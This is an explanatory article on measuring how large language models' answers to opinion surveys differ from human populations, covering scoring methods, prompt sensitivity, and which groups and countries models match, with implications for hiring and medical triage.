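# How the Opinions and Decisions of Large Language Models Differ from Those of the Population, and What This Means for Hiring and Medical Triage

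## What is compared when a model is set against a population

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People consult them about politics, work and health, some researchers try them as stand-ins for survey respondents, and employers and hospitals are interested in using them to sort applicants and patients. Their answers to opinion questions differ systematically from the public's, and critics often call this difference bias. The word covers several separate complaints, because a model can be compared with several things.

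In April 2017 Pew Research Center asked US adults how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence in the country. Thirty percent answered "a great deal", 29 percent "a fair amount", 27 percent "not too much" and 13 percent "not at all" (*American Trends Panel Wave 25 March & Wave 26 April*, 2017). Suppose a language model, given the same question and options, answers "a great deal" 99 times in 100. Its usual answer matches the public's modal (most common) answer, but it almost never gives the answers that about seven in ten Americans chose. To see this difference, one has to compare opinion distributions, meaning the share of answers each option receives.

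### Where the model's answers come from

A language model predicts how a text continues by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers run the model over an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this stage pre-training and its product a base model.

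A base model only continues text. After a poll question, it may produce an answer or another poll question, since questionnaires contain both. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, reward outputs that people rate well and penalise those that people rate badly. The assistant's answers can therefore reflect the views of internet writers, the raters, and the company that instructs the raters.

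The model is only one part of the product people use. Bengio and colleagues point out that ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A hiring tool likewise adds its own instructions and software, so a result for the model alone may not hold for the tool.

Researchers often estimate a model's opinion distribution directly from its answer probabilities. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) does this with the same gun question, which is part of OpinionQA, the paper's collection of survey questions for scoring models against the US public. The researchers label the options A to D, end the prompt with the word "Answer:", and look up the probability that the next token is each of the letters. The software reports these probabilities as logarithms. The paper's worked example uses text-davinci-003, an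 OpenAI model of that period, with a role prompt, which is an instruction to answer as a described person or group, in this case a Democrat. The values are −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", −13.4 for "not too much" and −14.8 for "not at all". Raising the number e to each of these powers gives probabilities of 0.549, 0.449 and two values of around one in a million. Dividing each by their sum gives 55 percent, 45 percent and almost zero for the other two. Santurkar and colleagues exclude the option of refusing to answer from this calculation and compare refusals separately.

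A user of a chatbot never sees such numbers. The user sees one answer, which the software draws at random according to the probabilities, and for that reason the same question can bring a different answer the next time. A setting called temperature governs how random the draw is. At temperature T the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they again add up to one. At 1 nothing changes, above 1 the probabilities move closer together, and below 1 the likeliest answer gains at the expense of the others. Suppose a model's probabilities on the gun question happened to equal the public's shares. Repeated answers would then fall out as follows, in percent:

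| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 30 | 34 | 49 | 100 |
| A fair amount | 29 | 32 | 35 | 0 |
| Not too much | 27 | 28 | 17 | 0 |
| Not at all | 13 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are the same in every column. At a very low temperature, a model whose probabilities exactly match the public's gives only the most likely answer, even if that answer leads by just one percentage point. A one-sided run of answers is therefore weak evidence about the underlying probabilities unless one knows the temperature.

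Besides reading probabilities, researchers can get a distribution in two other ways, which Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) describe in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. The first is to ask the question many times and count the answers. Gong and colleagues asked each question twenty times for each demographic group, so each share moves in steps of five percentage points. The second is to ask the model once what percentage of the group would pick each option. This answer is a forecast about other people, and a model can forecast well even if its own answers are lopsided. For example, it might correctly say that a weighted coin lands heads seven times in ten, yet produce "heads" nearly every time it is told to flip the coin. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, call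 this kind of discrepancy the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Two studies can therefore disagree about how close a model is to the public because they obtained its distribution in different ways.

### Where the public's answers come from

The human figures are also estimates. Pew Research Center's survey about guns asked 3,930 Americans from a standing panel, which Pew recruits by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Random selection gives nearly everyone a chance of being in the sample, but some kinds of people are more likely to reply than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting the responses. Pew weights its polls on traits including age, sex, education, voter registration and party.

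Suppose, with invented numbers, that college graduates make up half of a sample but a third of the adult population. To weight the sample, the pollster counts each graduate's answer as two thirds of an answer and everyone else's as one and a third. If 40 percent of the graduates and 25 percent of the others choose "a great deal", the raw figure is 32.5 percent and the weighted figure is 30 percent.

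Pew gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points either way for the full sample, so the survey cannot establish whether "a great deal" or "a fair amount" was the more common answer in 2017. Weighting also cannot correct dishonest answers, and Santurkar and colleagues note that Pew's panel has had trouble with respondents who give the answer that sounds acceptable. Small gaps between a model and a poll therefore deserve little attention, but the 69-point gap between 30 percent and 99 percent is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

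The comparison also has to specify a population. In Pew Research Center's *America's Complex Relationship With Guns*, 60 percent of all U.S. adults said legal access to guns contributes a great deal or a fair amount to gun violence. The share was 76 percent among Democrats and 39 percent among Republicans, counting those who lean towards each party, and 44 percent among gun owners. A model that put 60 percent of its probability on those two answers would match the figure for all adults but not the figure for either party. We could not infer from this whether it would match Canadians, or Americans ten years later.

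### What "the model's opinion" can mean

Researchers use "a model's opinions" as shorthand. Santurkar and colleagues write in a footnote that "we do not view LMs as having their own opinions"; they treat the outputs as reflecting the people who helped make the model. The phrase can safely mean a regular pattern in outputs, in which a model given a particular wording, set of answer options and temperature produces each answer in a particular proportion. It does not imply that the model believes anything, cares about an issue such as guns, or would act on its answer if given a decision to make.

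The two distributions also describe different things. If 30 percent of Americans choose "a great deal", each of those people gave one answer, and most could defend it. A model's 30 percent probability for that option is how often one program would choose it over many draws. In a policy brief on their work, Santurkar and colleagues state their assumption that a poll of a model can be compared with a poll of people. The assumption is reasonable for many purposes, since a thousand users who each ask once will receive something like a thousand draws.

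The pattern of answers also depends on how the question is asked. The essay *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* describes early versions of ChatGPT that mostly declined when users asked openly for their political views, but usually picked an option when the format forced a choice. Neither behaviour is more the model's real opinion than the other. People's answers also vary with the wording and the order of options, but it makes sense to ask which of a person's answers was sincere.

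### Three benchmarks that all go by the name of bias

So far, the model has been compared with public opinion. A critic who calls a model biased may instead mean that it chooses differently from the people who now make the decisions, such as recruiters, triage nurses or physicians, or that it treats two cases differently when they are equal in every respect that ought to count. Testers can check for this last kind of bias without a human reference group by running a paired audit, in which they submit two cases that are identical except for one detail, such as the name, and compare the decisions.

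A model can pass one of these benchmarks and fail another. One of the Pew questions in OpinionQA is whether men or women in top business positions are better at working out compromises, with "no difference" as a third option. In an invented public, 30 percent answer "men", 10 percent "women" and 60 percent "no difference", and a model's answers have exactly the same shares, so it matches that public perfectly. An employer then uses the model to fill a post that calls for compromise. It gives the model pairs of applications that differ only in whether the first name is a man's or a woman's, with one interview for each pair. If the model's choices follow its survey answers, and chance decides where it finds no difference, the man gets the interview in 60 pairs out of 100 and the woman in 40. By reproducing the public's preference for men, the model discriminates against women, with a callback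 gap (the difference between the two groups' rates of being advanced to an interview) of 20 percentage points.

The example assumes that the model carries its survey answers over into its hiring decisions, but whether real models do this is an open question. The example also leaves out the firm's recruiters. If they have been picking the man in 60 pairs out of 100, the model matches them too, and an evaluation based on agreement with past decisions would not reveal a problem. If the employer then removes the names, the two applications in each pair become indistinguishable and the gap closes. The model now differs from both the public and the recruiters because it treats equal applicants equally.

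Triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, has a standard of correctness, which opinion polls lack. In a hypothetical emergency department, a man and a woman arrive with the same chest pain, pulse, blood pressure and history. The clinical standard puts both on the second most urgent of five levels, but the nurses tend to put the woman on the third. A model that copies the nurses' ratings agrees with them in every case, but it fails the paired audit and under-triages the woman, rating her as less urgent than the standard requires. A model that puts both patients on the third level passes the paired audit but under-triages both, so they wait too long.

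Equal treatment therefore rules out one kind of error but not others. It also depends on someone deciding which cases are equal. A patient's name has no bearing on the urgency of chest pain, but age often does, because it changes the likelihood of a heart attack. A model that rates a man of 70 as more urgent than a man of 25 with the same complaint may therefore be medically correct. A paired audit cannot settle which details should count, so someone has to decide that beforehand, on medical or moral grounds.

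The right benchmark depends on the job. A pollster who wants synthetic respondents, models given role prompts in place of people, needs the full distribution of opinions in the population under study, including its prejudices, because a survey that hid them would be wrong. For a chatbot that discusses politics with the general public, the same comparison can reveal a slant, although people dispute whether such a chatbot ought to match the public. In hiring, the benchmark is equal treatment, alongside evidence that the people selected can do the work. The public's views of men and women as executives are irrelevant, and the recruiters' record is useful mainly for showing what would change if the tool replaced them. For rating urgency, the clinical standard comes first, with equal treatment alongside it, and agreement with nurses and physicians is useful only to the extent that they agree with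 the standard themselves. Choosing a benchmark is harder when care is scarce. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed, clinical facts can indicate who is more likely to survive, but whether survival should outweigh age or waiting time is a question of values. There is a case for considering the public's opinions alongside physicians' on that question, but not on how to interpret chest pain.

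## How a gap between model and public is measured

To measure the gap, researchers choose a population and a set of questions, put the questions to the model, turn its output into an opinion distribution, and compute how far that distribution is from the public's. Much of the later work follows the pattern of OpinionQA, the collection that includes the gun question. Santurkar and colleagues took its 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls conducted from 2017 to 2021, which also supplied the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, widowed people and people aged 65 or over. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter, and scored each model against the public and each group. A mistake at an early step carries through to the final score and can't be detected from the score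 alone.

### Choosing the population and the questions

An overall score is an average over questions, so topics with more questions count for more. OpinionQA has 155 questions on attitudes to gender and 73 on guns, but only 12 on religion and four on abortion. A model could score zero on all four abortion questions and lose less than 0.003 from an overall score that runs from 0 to 1. Measuring the gap on abortion therefore requires looking at those four questions separately, and four is a small number to generalise from.

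If a model's answers differ from those in a 2017 poll, part of the difference may also come from changes in public opinion since then. Another problem with well-known surveys is that the model's training text may include both the questions and the published results. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) raise this concern in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* about the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey that many studies of language models use. They instead used the European Social Survey, which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel answered in 2023 and 2024. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the European survey has run since 2002 and repeats some of its questions.

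### Computing the distance

The OpinionQA score starts from the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement along the answer scale that turns one opinion distribution into another. Santurkar and colleagues number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, and moving one percent of the answers by one option adds 0.01 to the distance. With N options the distance can be at most N − 1, which happens when everyone in one group picks the first option and everyone in the other picks the last. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting the result from one gives a score between 0 and 1 for each question. The alignment of two distributions is the average of these scores:

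alignment = average over all questions of [1 − WD / (N − 1)]

Here WD is the Wasserstein distance on a question. Representativeness is the alignment between a population's answers and those a model gives without a role prompt.

The answers on a survey scale usually have an order, which many common measures of distance ignore. Suppose everyone in a population answers "a great deal" to the gun question, while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". A measure that compares only the share of answers each option gets puts both models at the maximum distance, because neither ever gives the public's answer. The Wasserstein distance, which takes the order into account, is one for the first model and three for the second, so their scores are 0.67 and 0.

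Numbering the options assumes that the steps between them are equal, although people may feel that "not too much" is closer to "not at all" than to "a fair amount". Some answers also have no natural place in the order, so Santurkar and colleagues give a final option such as "neither good nor bad" the average value of the other options.

Suppose that on a question with four ordered options, the public splits 40/30/20/10 and a model splits 5/15/30/50. The quickest way to find the Wasserstein distance is to compare running totals from the left. After the first three options, the public's totals are 40, 70 and 90 percent, and the model's are 5, 20 and 50 percent. The differences of 35, 50 and 40 points add up to 125 points, or a distance of 1.25. Dividing this by three and subtracting the result from one gives a score of 0.58.

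By the same method, a model that always picks the second option scores 0.73, and a model that answers at random, choosing each option a quarter of the time, scores 0.83. The random model scores highest even though its answers have nothing to do with the question, because they cover the whole scale and so are never far from anyone's. A model that splits 70/20/7/3 leans the same way as the public, only more strongly, and ranks the four options in the same order, yet it scores 0.81, slightly below random. A high score means that little movement would turn one distribution into the other, so a model can score high without sharing the public's views.

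### Other scores

Two other measures appear often in this literature. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, using the mathematics of information. Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the shares, so that a difference between 0 and 5 percent counts for more than one between 45 and 50 percent. Both run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common, and both ignore the order of the options. Applied to the three models in the example, they give the following results:

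| Model's answers (percent) | Alignment (1 = identical) | Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 = identical) | Hellinger distance (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 15 / 30 / 50 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The model that leans the opposite way from the public scores worst of the three on alignment, but the model that gives only one answer scores worst on the two measures that ignore the order of the answer options. Both defects are real, since the first model has a realistic spread of opinion centred on the wrong side and the second has no spread at all. A researcher who reports only one measure has decided, perhaps without noticing, which defect matters more.

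Wightman and colleagues compare models with individual respondents. They asked ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each question 20 times and kept each model's most common answer. They then measured how far each respondent's answer lay from the model's on the scale, and averaged these distances over the questions. This gives each person one score, which lets researchers study the effects of education, religion and country together.

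Using a single answer for the model discards the spread of its answers. In the example, 5/15/30/50 would become "option four", and the score would fall from 0.58 to 0.33 if we again divide distances by three. A score of this kind also favours answers in the middle. The best single answer to the 40/30/20/10 public is option two, at 0.73, while the public's most common answer, option one, gets only 0.67. Mistral Large tends to choose the middle of the scale, and its overall score of 0.71 is the second highest of the ten models. Wightman and colleagues therefore calculated how an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint would score with each group. Some groups give more extreme answers than others, but this did not explain the main differences they found between groups.

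### Human yardsticks

A score of 0.80 is hard to interpret without a comparison. The lowest possible score is often above zero. Against the 40/30/20/10 public, for example, it is 0.33, which a model gets by always picking option four. To get a comparison, researchers apply the same formula to pairs of human groups. On the gun question, 76 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans gave one of the first two answers. If we merge the four options into two, the Wasserstein distance between the parties is 0.37 and their alignment is 0.63. Answering by coin toss would score 0.90 against all adults, 60 percent of whom gave one of the first two answers.

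Santurkar and colleagues found that most of their models were about as far from the US public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. The models' distance is an average over the whole collection of questions, while the parties' distance covers only climate change, a topic on which they are known to disagree. The comparison therefore does not show that the models are as far from the public on climate change, or that the parties are as far apart on everything else. Santurkar and colleagues also made a stricter comparison, using all the questions for both sides, and found that each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any of the nine models was.

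A model prompted to answer as a member of a group can be compared with a baseline that ignores the group and always predicts the survey's average distribution. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested models on up to 687 narrow groups, each with its own combination of traits such as country, age, sex and employment, and scored the answers by the same method as OpinionQA. The models' median score was 0.83. The baseline scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and matched or beat the model in 157 of 164 tests. The baseline has an advantage because it uses the survey's own results, which the models don't have. Even so, a score of 0.83 is not evidence that a model can reproduce the differences between groups.

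### Option order and letter labels

The second step, asking the model, can affect the answer as much as the model's training does. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models, from small early ones to GPT-4. It used the OpinionQA prompt and compared the models' answer probabilities with the replies of about 3.2 million people.

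They first tested whether the models preferred the letter A. They presented each question with its answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many, while the letters stayed in place. A model that responds only to the content would then choose A as often as any other letter, for example half the time when there are two options. Every model departed substantially from this, most strongly those with a few billion weights or fewer. With GPT-2, reversing the two answers to the question about a person's sex could change the apparent population from mostly male to mostly female.

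The researchers then averaged each model's probabilities over the different answer orders, which cancels any preference for a letter or position. The base models' answers became almost evenly split across the options on every question. The answers of models with post-training varied more from question to question, but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

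One objection is that these questions ask for facts about a person, such as whether they have health insurance or have given birth in the past year. A model has no such facts to report, so spreading its answers evenly across the options may be reasonable. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested the Pew questions from OpinionQA and two international opinion surveys, and again the models scored as more similar to groups whose answers were more evenly spread. This offers a different explanation for some of the findings about which groups models resemble, since a model that answers almost at random will always seem closest to the most divided group.

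Santurkar and colleagues had also checked the effect of order. When they repeated their analysis with the options shuffled, the scores fell a little, but the ranking of the models and the groups closest to them stayed largely the same. Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers averaged. If a model that always picks A is given the question from the worked example with the options in random order, it gives one answer each time, and its scores average 0.58. If we first average its answers over all orders, we get an even split, which scores 0.83. Shuffling each question once and averaging the scores therefore does not remove the letter preference the way averaging the answers does.

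The effect of an even spread also appears in a more recent model. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, to state what percentage of people would choose each option, without naming a country. They compared its replies with the answers of 66 countries and territories in the World Values Survey. Mongolia was the second-closest match, level with the United States, although the model's training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are almost evenly spread across the options, and the model's percentages were also rather even.

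### Forced choices, free text and refusals

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot do not give it four lettered options to choose from. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined how much this difference matters with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Each of its 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", has four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The researchers found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts that pushed the model to choose one of the four answers.

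Röttger and colleagues first showed ten models the propositions and the four options without pressing them to choose one. They set the temperature to zero and counted how often the reply was one of the options. Four of the models, three of them versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, never gave a valid answer. A version of Mistral 7B had the highest rate, with valid answers to 76 percent of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only six were outright refusals.

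They then added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with the claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model did not choose. GPT-4 still gave hardly any valid answers, GPT-3.5 usually complied, and Llama 2 obeyed plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. The share of usable answers, and therefore which propositions a model's political position was based on, depended on an instruction that earlier papers had often not published.

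Small changes in wording also changed the results. The researchers tried ten versions of the opening question on the two models that complied best, GPT-3.5 and Mistral. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, its position moved from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic scale, where negative numbers mean left, and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social scale, where they mean libertarian. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Across the ten versions, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart in every version, so the direction of the result was much more stable than its size.

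In a last experiment, the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post or an opinion piece that takes a clear stance, and used GPT-4 to classify whether each reply agreed or disagreed. Its classifications matched those of human readers in at least 99 percent of a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. About two thirds of the changes on the economic scale were towards the right.

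The one-way pattern suggests that the format encourages agreement. If a model tends to agree with whatever statement it sees, its apparent politics will depend on how many of the statements lean left. An earlier experiment reviewed by Röttger and colleagues is consistent with this, since GPT-3.5 looked considerably more centrist when the propositions were negated. A questionnaire with equal numbers of statements leaning each way would reduce this problem, but the multiple-choice answers would still not be a good guide to what the model writes in an essay.

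Researchers have continued to use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different political questionnaires. It also limits its conclusions to positions on this test rather than political reasoning in general. This is a fair use of the test, since a fixed format can show whether models differ under the same conditions.

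Refusals complicate measurement even when researchers do not force an answer. In OpinionQA, models with post-training chose the option "Refused" only 1 to 2 percent of the time. This is compatible with the evasive replies that Röttger and colleagues found, because OpinionQA measures only the probabilities of the answer letters, so a reply that would have begun with "As an AI" does not show up as a refusal. Wightman and colleagues let their ten models reply freely and then extracted the answers. Refusals and unusable replies ranged from 0.8 percent of replies for Mistral Large to 20.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

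To put the models on equal terms, the comparison excludes eight of the 53 items, each of which at least one model never answered. Most of these concerned controversial topics or particular institutions. Excluding them lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.61 to 0.58 and left Claude Opus 4.7's at 0.75. This is reasonable for ranking models, but the score no longer covers some of the subjects on which people most want to know whether a model is slanted.

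### The language of the question

People answer multinational surveys in their own languages, but researchers often give the questions to models in English. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested the effect of language with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. They hired experienced translators and had several people translate some of the same questions to check for consistency. For the open model Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, switching from English to Sinhala reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.47 to 0.32. For a very small Llama model in Taiwan, switching to Chinese reduced it only from 0.88 to 0.81, still far from the public.

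The Hellinger distances hardly changed in either case, so the size of the benefit depends on the measure as well as the model. The results provide no general way to convert an English score into a score for another language. Wightman and colleagues prompted their models only in English for all 30 countries, so they compared English answers with those of people who mostly answered in other languages.

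### Reading out the answer

Letter probabilities give an exact distribution from a single query, but they can be misleading if the model was unlikely to reply with a letter. Santurkar and colleagues found that the answer options received at least 30 percent of the total probability on average, which they considered adequate. The calculation discards the rest and scales up what remains, so for some models it may have excluded most of the probability.

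The method is also becoming harder to apply because some current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the first token is the start of that reasoning. Da Silva and colleagues could not obtain usable answer probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning switched on, so they had to sample complete answers, as a user would receive them.

Sampling introduces its own error. If a model chooses an option 30 percent of the time, an estimate from 20 draws will typically be off by about ten percentage points. For models that allowed both methods, da Silva and colleagues compared rankings based on probabilities with rankings based on sampled answers. On their combined score for how well a model reproduces a population, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 across four questions. The correlation varied more, from 0.50 to 0.91, for the measure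 of whether a model's answers differ as much between groups as people's do. Anyone claiming that models exaggerate or flatten the differences between groups should therefore state which method produced the result.

Asking the model to state percentages can change the result more. When Liu and colleagues gave three open models role prompts for countries in the World Values Survey, the stated percentages had an average alignment of 0.84 to 0.88 with the countries' real answers, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the same models' letter probabilities. Without a role prompt, the two methods gave the same most likely option on only 56 to 68 percent of the questions. A researcher forecasting a survey may prefer the stated percentages, but the knowledge-to-simulation gap makes them a poor guide to the model's own answers.

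### What a sound measurement needs

Researchers should first decide what the measurement is for, because its purpose determines the format of the test. Röttger and colleagues recommend using tests that resemble how people will use the model and limiting conclusions to the setting tested. To find out whether a chatbot slants the essays it helps people write, researchers should collect such essays. If a company wants to use a model in place of survey respondents, a multiple-choice questionnaire is the right format, and the population, date and language should match those of the survey it hopes to replace.

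Within that format, the researcher should vary every detail that ought not to affect the answer. Unordered options should appear in many different orders, and the researcher should average the answers before computing a distance. Pew keeps ordered scales in order on the grounds that the order carries information for respondents. Showing such a scale once forwards and once backwards preserves that information and still exposes a preference for the first option. The researcher also needs to test several wordings of the question and report the spread of results across them along with the average. The report should include the exact prompts, the temperature and the rule for turning replies into answers.

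Each score should be compared with a baseline. Random answers show what a model could score with no knowledge of the question, and for role prompts, the population's average distribution shows what it could score with no knowledge of the group. Any comparison with humans should use the same questions as the model's score. An alignment score can hide both a lack of spread and a wrong direction, so studies should also publish the answer distributions, at least for the most important questions. They should report refusals next to the score and list the questions dropped because of them.

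The margin of error has to include uncertainty from the model as well as the survey. Wightman and colleagues give DeepSeek V4 a score of 0.608, and with 50,116 respondents, the 95 percent interval from the survey alone is less than 0.001 wide. When they also allowed for variation in the model's answers over 20 attempts and for questions that might drop out through refusals, the interval ran from 0.594 to 0.650. The differences between groups of respondents stayed much the same throughout, so comparisons between groups are more trustworthy than any model's absolute score. The calculation does not cover changes in wording, which they did not test.

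## Whose survey answers the models come closest to

Without a role prompt, a model's answers can differ greatly from those of the public as a whole and still be closer to some groups' answers than to others'. Even the closest group's answers may differ greatly from the model's, so saying that a model "resembles" liberals or Swedes means only that its answers are closer to theirs than to those of the other groups compared.

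### American groups in 2023

When Santurkar and colleagues compared their nine models with the 60 American groups, the base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderate political views and a Protestant or Roman Catholic affiliation. A post-trained model from AI21 Labs gave similar results. OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well off. One of them, text-davinci-003, was less representative of the whole American public than davinci, an OpenAI base model.

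Every model matched some groups poorly, including people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues looked at one trait at a time, so these results may overlap. Most widowed people are old, so the poor match for both groups may have a single cause. The base models' closeness to people on lower incomes may come partly from near-random answers, which are closest to those of the most divided groups.

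The best-matched group also changed with the topic. Santurkar and colleagues identified the group each model matched best on average across 23 topics, but that group came first on fairly few of the individual topics. OpenAI's two newest models, which were closest to liberals overall, came closest to conservatives on religion, although the collection has only 12 questions on that subject. These models' overall match with liberals is therefore a poor guide to their answers on any one topic.

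### Ten current models and thirty countries

The fullest recent evidence comes from Wightman and colleagues, who compared ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral with people in 30 countries. They used 47 questions from the European Social Survey on subjects such as trust, climate change, gender equality, gay rights and personal values, and asked the models all of them in English.

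The table gives each model's average score on the questions that all ten answered. The intervals allow for variation in both the model's answers and the survey sample. The last column gives the standard deviation of the 30 country averages, which is larger when a model matches some countries much better than others.

| Model | Score (1 = identical answers) | 95 percent interval | Spread between countries |
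|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 | 0.742–0.757 | 0.021 |
| Mistral Large | 0.708 | 0.704–0.712 | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.703 | 0.696–0.710 | 0.032 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.699 | 0.688–0.706 | 0.026 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.611 | 0.590–0.625 | 0.023 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.608 | 0.594–0.650 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.591 | 0.568–0.595 | 0.025 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 0.584 | 0.567–0.594 | 0.030 |
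| GPT-5.5 | 0.581 | 0.569–0.591 | 0.025 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning effort | 0.581 | 0.569–0.589 | 0.030 |

Like Mistral Large, one Claude Opus model tends to choose the middle of the scale, which raises its score (Wightman and colleagues name version 4.7 in their main text and 4.6 in their appendix). The ranking therefore does not show that Anthropic's models share Europeans' values more than OpenAI's do. The differences between groups are more informative than the ranking, because the same groups tended to score above or below average with most of the models.

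People with more education matched the models better, with a noticeable step up from a master's degree to a doctorate. So did people in white-collar occupations and people with higher incomes. The average gap between those who felt most and least comfortable on their household's income was 0.039. Unemployed people scored below average, as did people who did not consider themselves part of their country's ethnic majority. Women scored only 0.01 higher than men.

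How closely the models matched people's answers varied more by religion than by any other social trait. The more religious respondents were, the less closely they matched the models. Protestants matched best and Muslims worst, with a gap of 0.051 between their scores. On a question with five options, this means the models' answers were on average about a quarter of a step further from Muslims' answers than from Protestants'. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions on gay rights and gender equality may explain much of the religious difference, because most models either refuse them or answer in favour of equal rights. In that case the score would reflect traditional opinions, which are more common in some religious groups, rather than religion itself.

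Some expected patterns did not appear. People living on farms or in the countryside matched the models best of all the residential groups, and city dwellers did not generally match them better than others. People who spent the most time online matched better than average, as one might expect if they write more of the models' training text, but so did people who spent little or no time online. The youngest and oldest respondents both matched worse than average overall, but the pattern reversed between models, so how well a young or old person matched depended mainly on the model.

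Country mattered more than any single social trait. The models came closest to people in Scandinavia and central Europe and were furthest from people in some Balkan and Baltic countries. The gap between Sweden, the best-matched, and Bulgaria, the worst-matched, was 0.090.

Most of the difference between countries remains among people with similar social positions. Wightman and colleagues tested whether Sweden scores higher only because more Swedes have the traits that go with a good match, such as a university degree. They reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other traits. The spread between countries shrank by no more than 15 percent for any model. Religion may account for somewhat more of the gap than the researchers measured, because the reweighting did not completely even out religious denomination.

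Country alone explained 7 percent of the variation in individuals' scores for Mistral Large, 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 15 and 22 percent for the other eight models. The 15 social traits together explained about as much as country did, or less. Country and traits combined explained between 28 percent (DeepSeek V4) and 43 percent (Claude Opus 4.7). More than half of the variation therefore lies between people who are alike on all these measures. A Swedish Protestant with a doctorate is more likely to agree with a model than a Bulgarian Muslim who left school early, but many individuals do not fit this pattern.

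How much country matters also depends on the questions. Twenty-one of them describe a person who holds a general value, such as caring for nature or wanting to be rich, and ask respondents how much they resemble that person. When only these questions were counted, country explained much less of the results for six models (the OpenAI and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium), so the national differences for those models come largely from questions about politics and society. But for Claude Opus 4.6, country still explained far more than the social traits did.

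### Outside Europe and the United States

The first worldwide comparisons appeared soon after OpinionQA. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. The paper tested a single assistant model and found that its default answers were closer to those of some populations than others. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) then placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on a map of world cultures with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. All five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, at the secular and self-expressive end, according to the summary in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026).

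Liu, Kaneko and Chu extended the comparison to seven models and 64 countries in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). They found that the models matched a few countries well and most countries poorly. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that the models matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst. Chile is Spanish-speaking, so the divide is not simply between English-speaking countries and the rest.

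The developer's nationality does not seem to explain it either. The French and Chinese models in Wightman and colleagues' study favoured broadly the same groups as the American ones. Czolgowski and Iyasele prompted an American, a Polish and a Chinese model to answer as people from those three countries, and none did best on its home population. The Chinese model, a small version of Qwen3, had its worst result with Chinese people.

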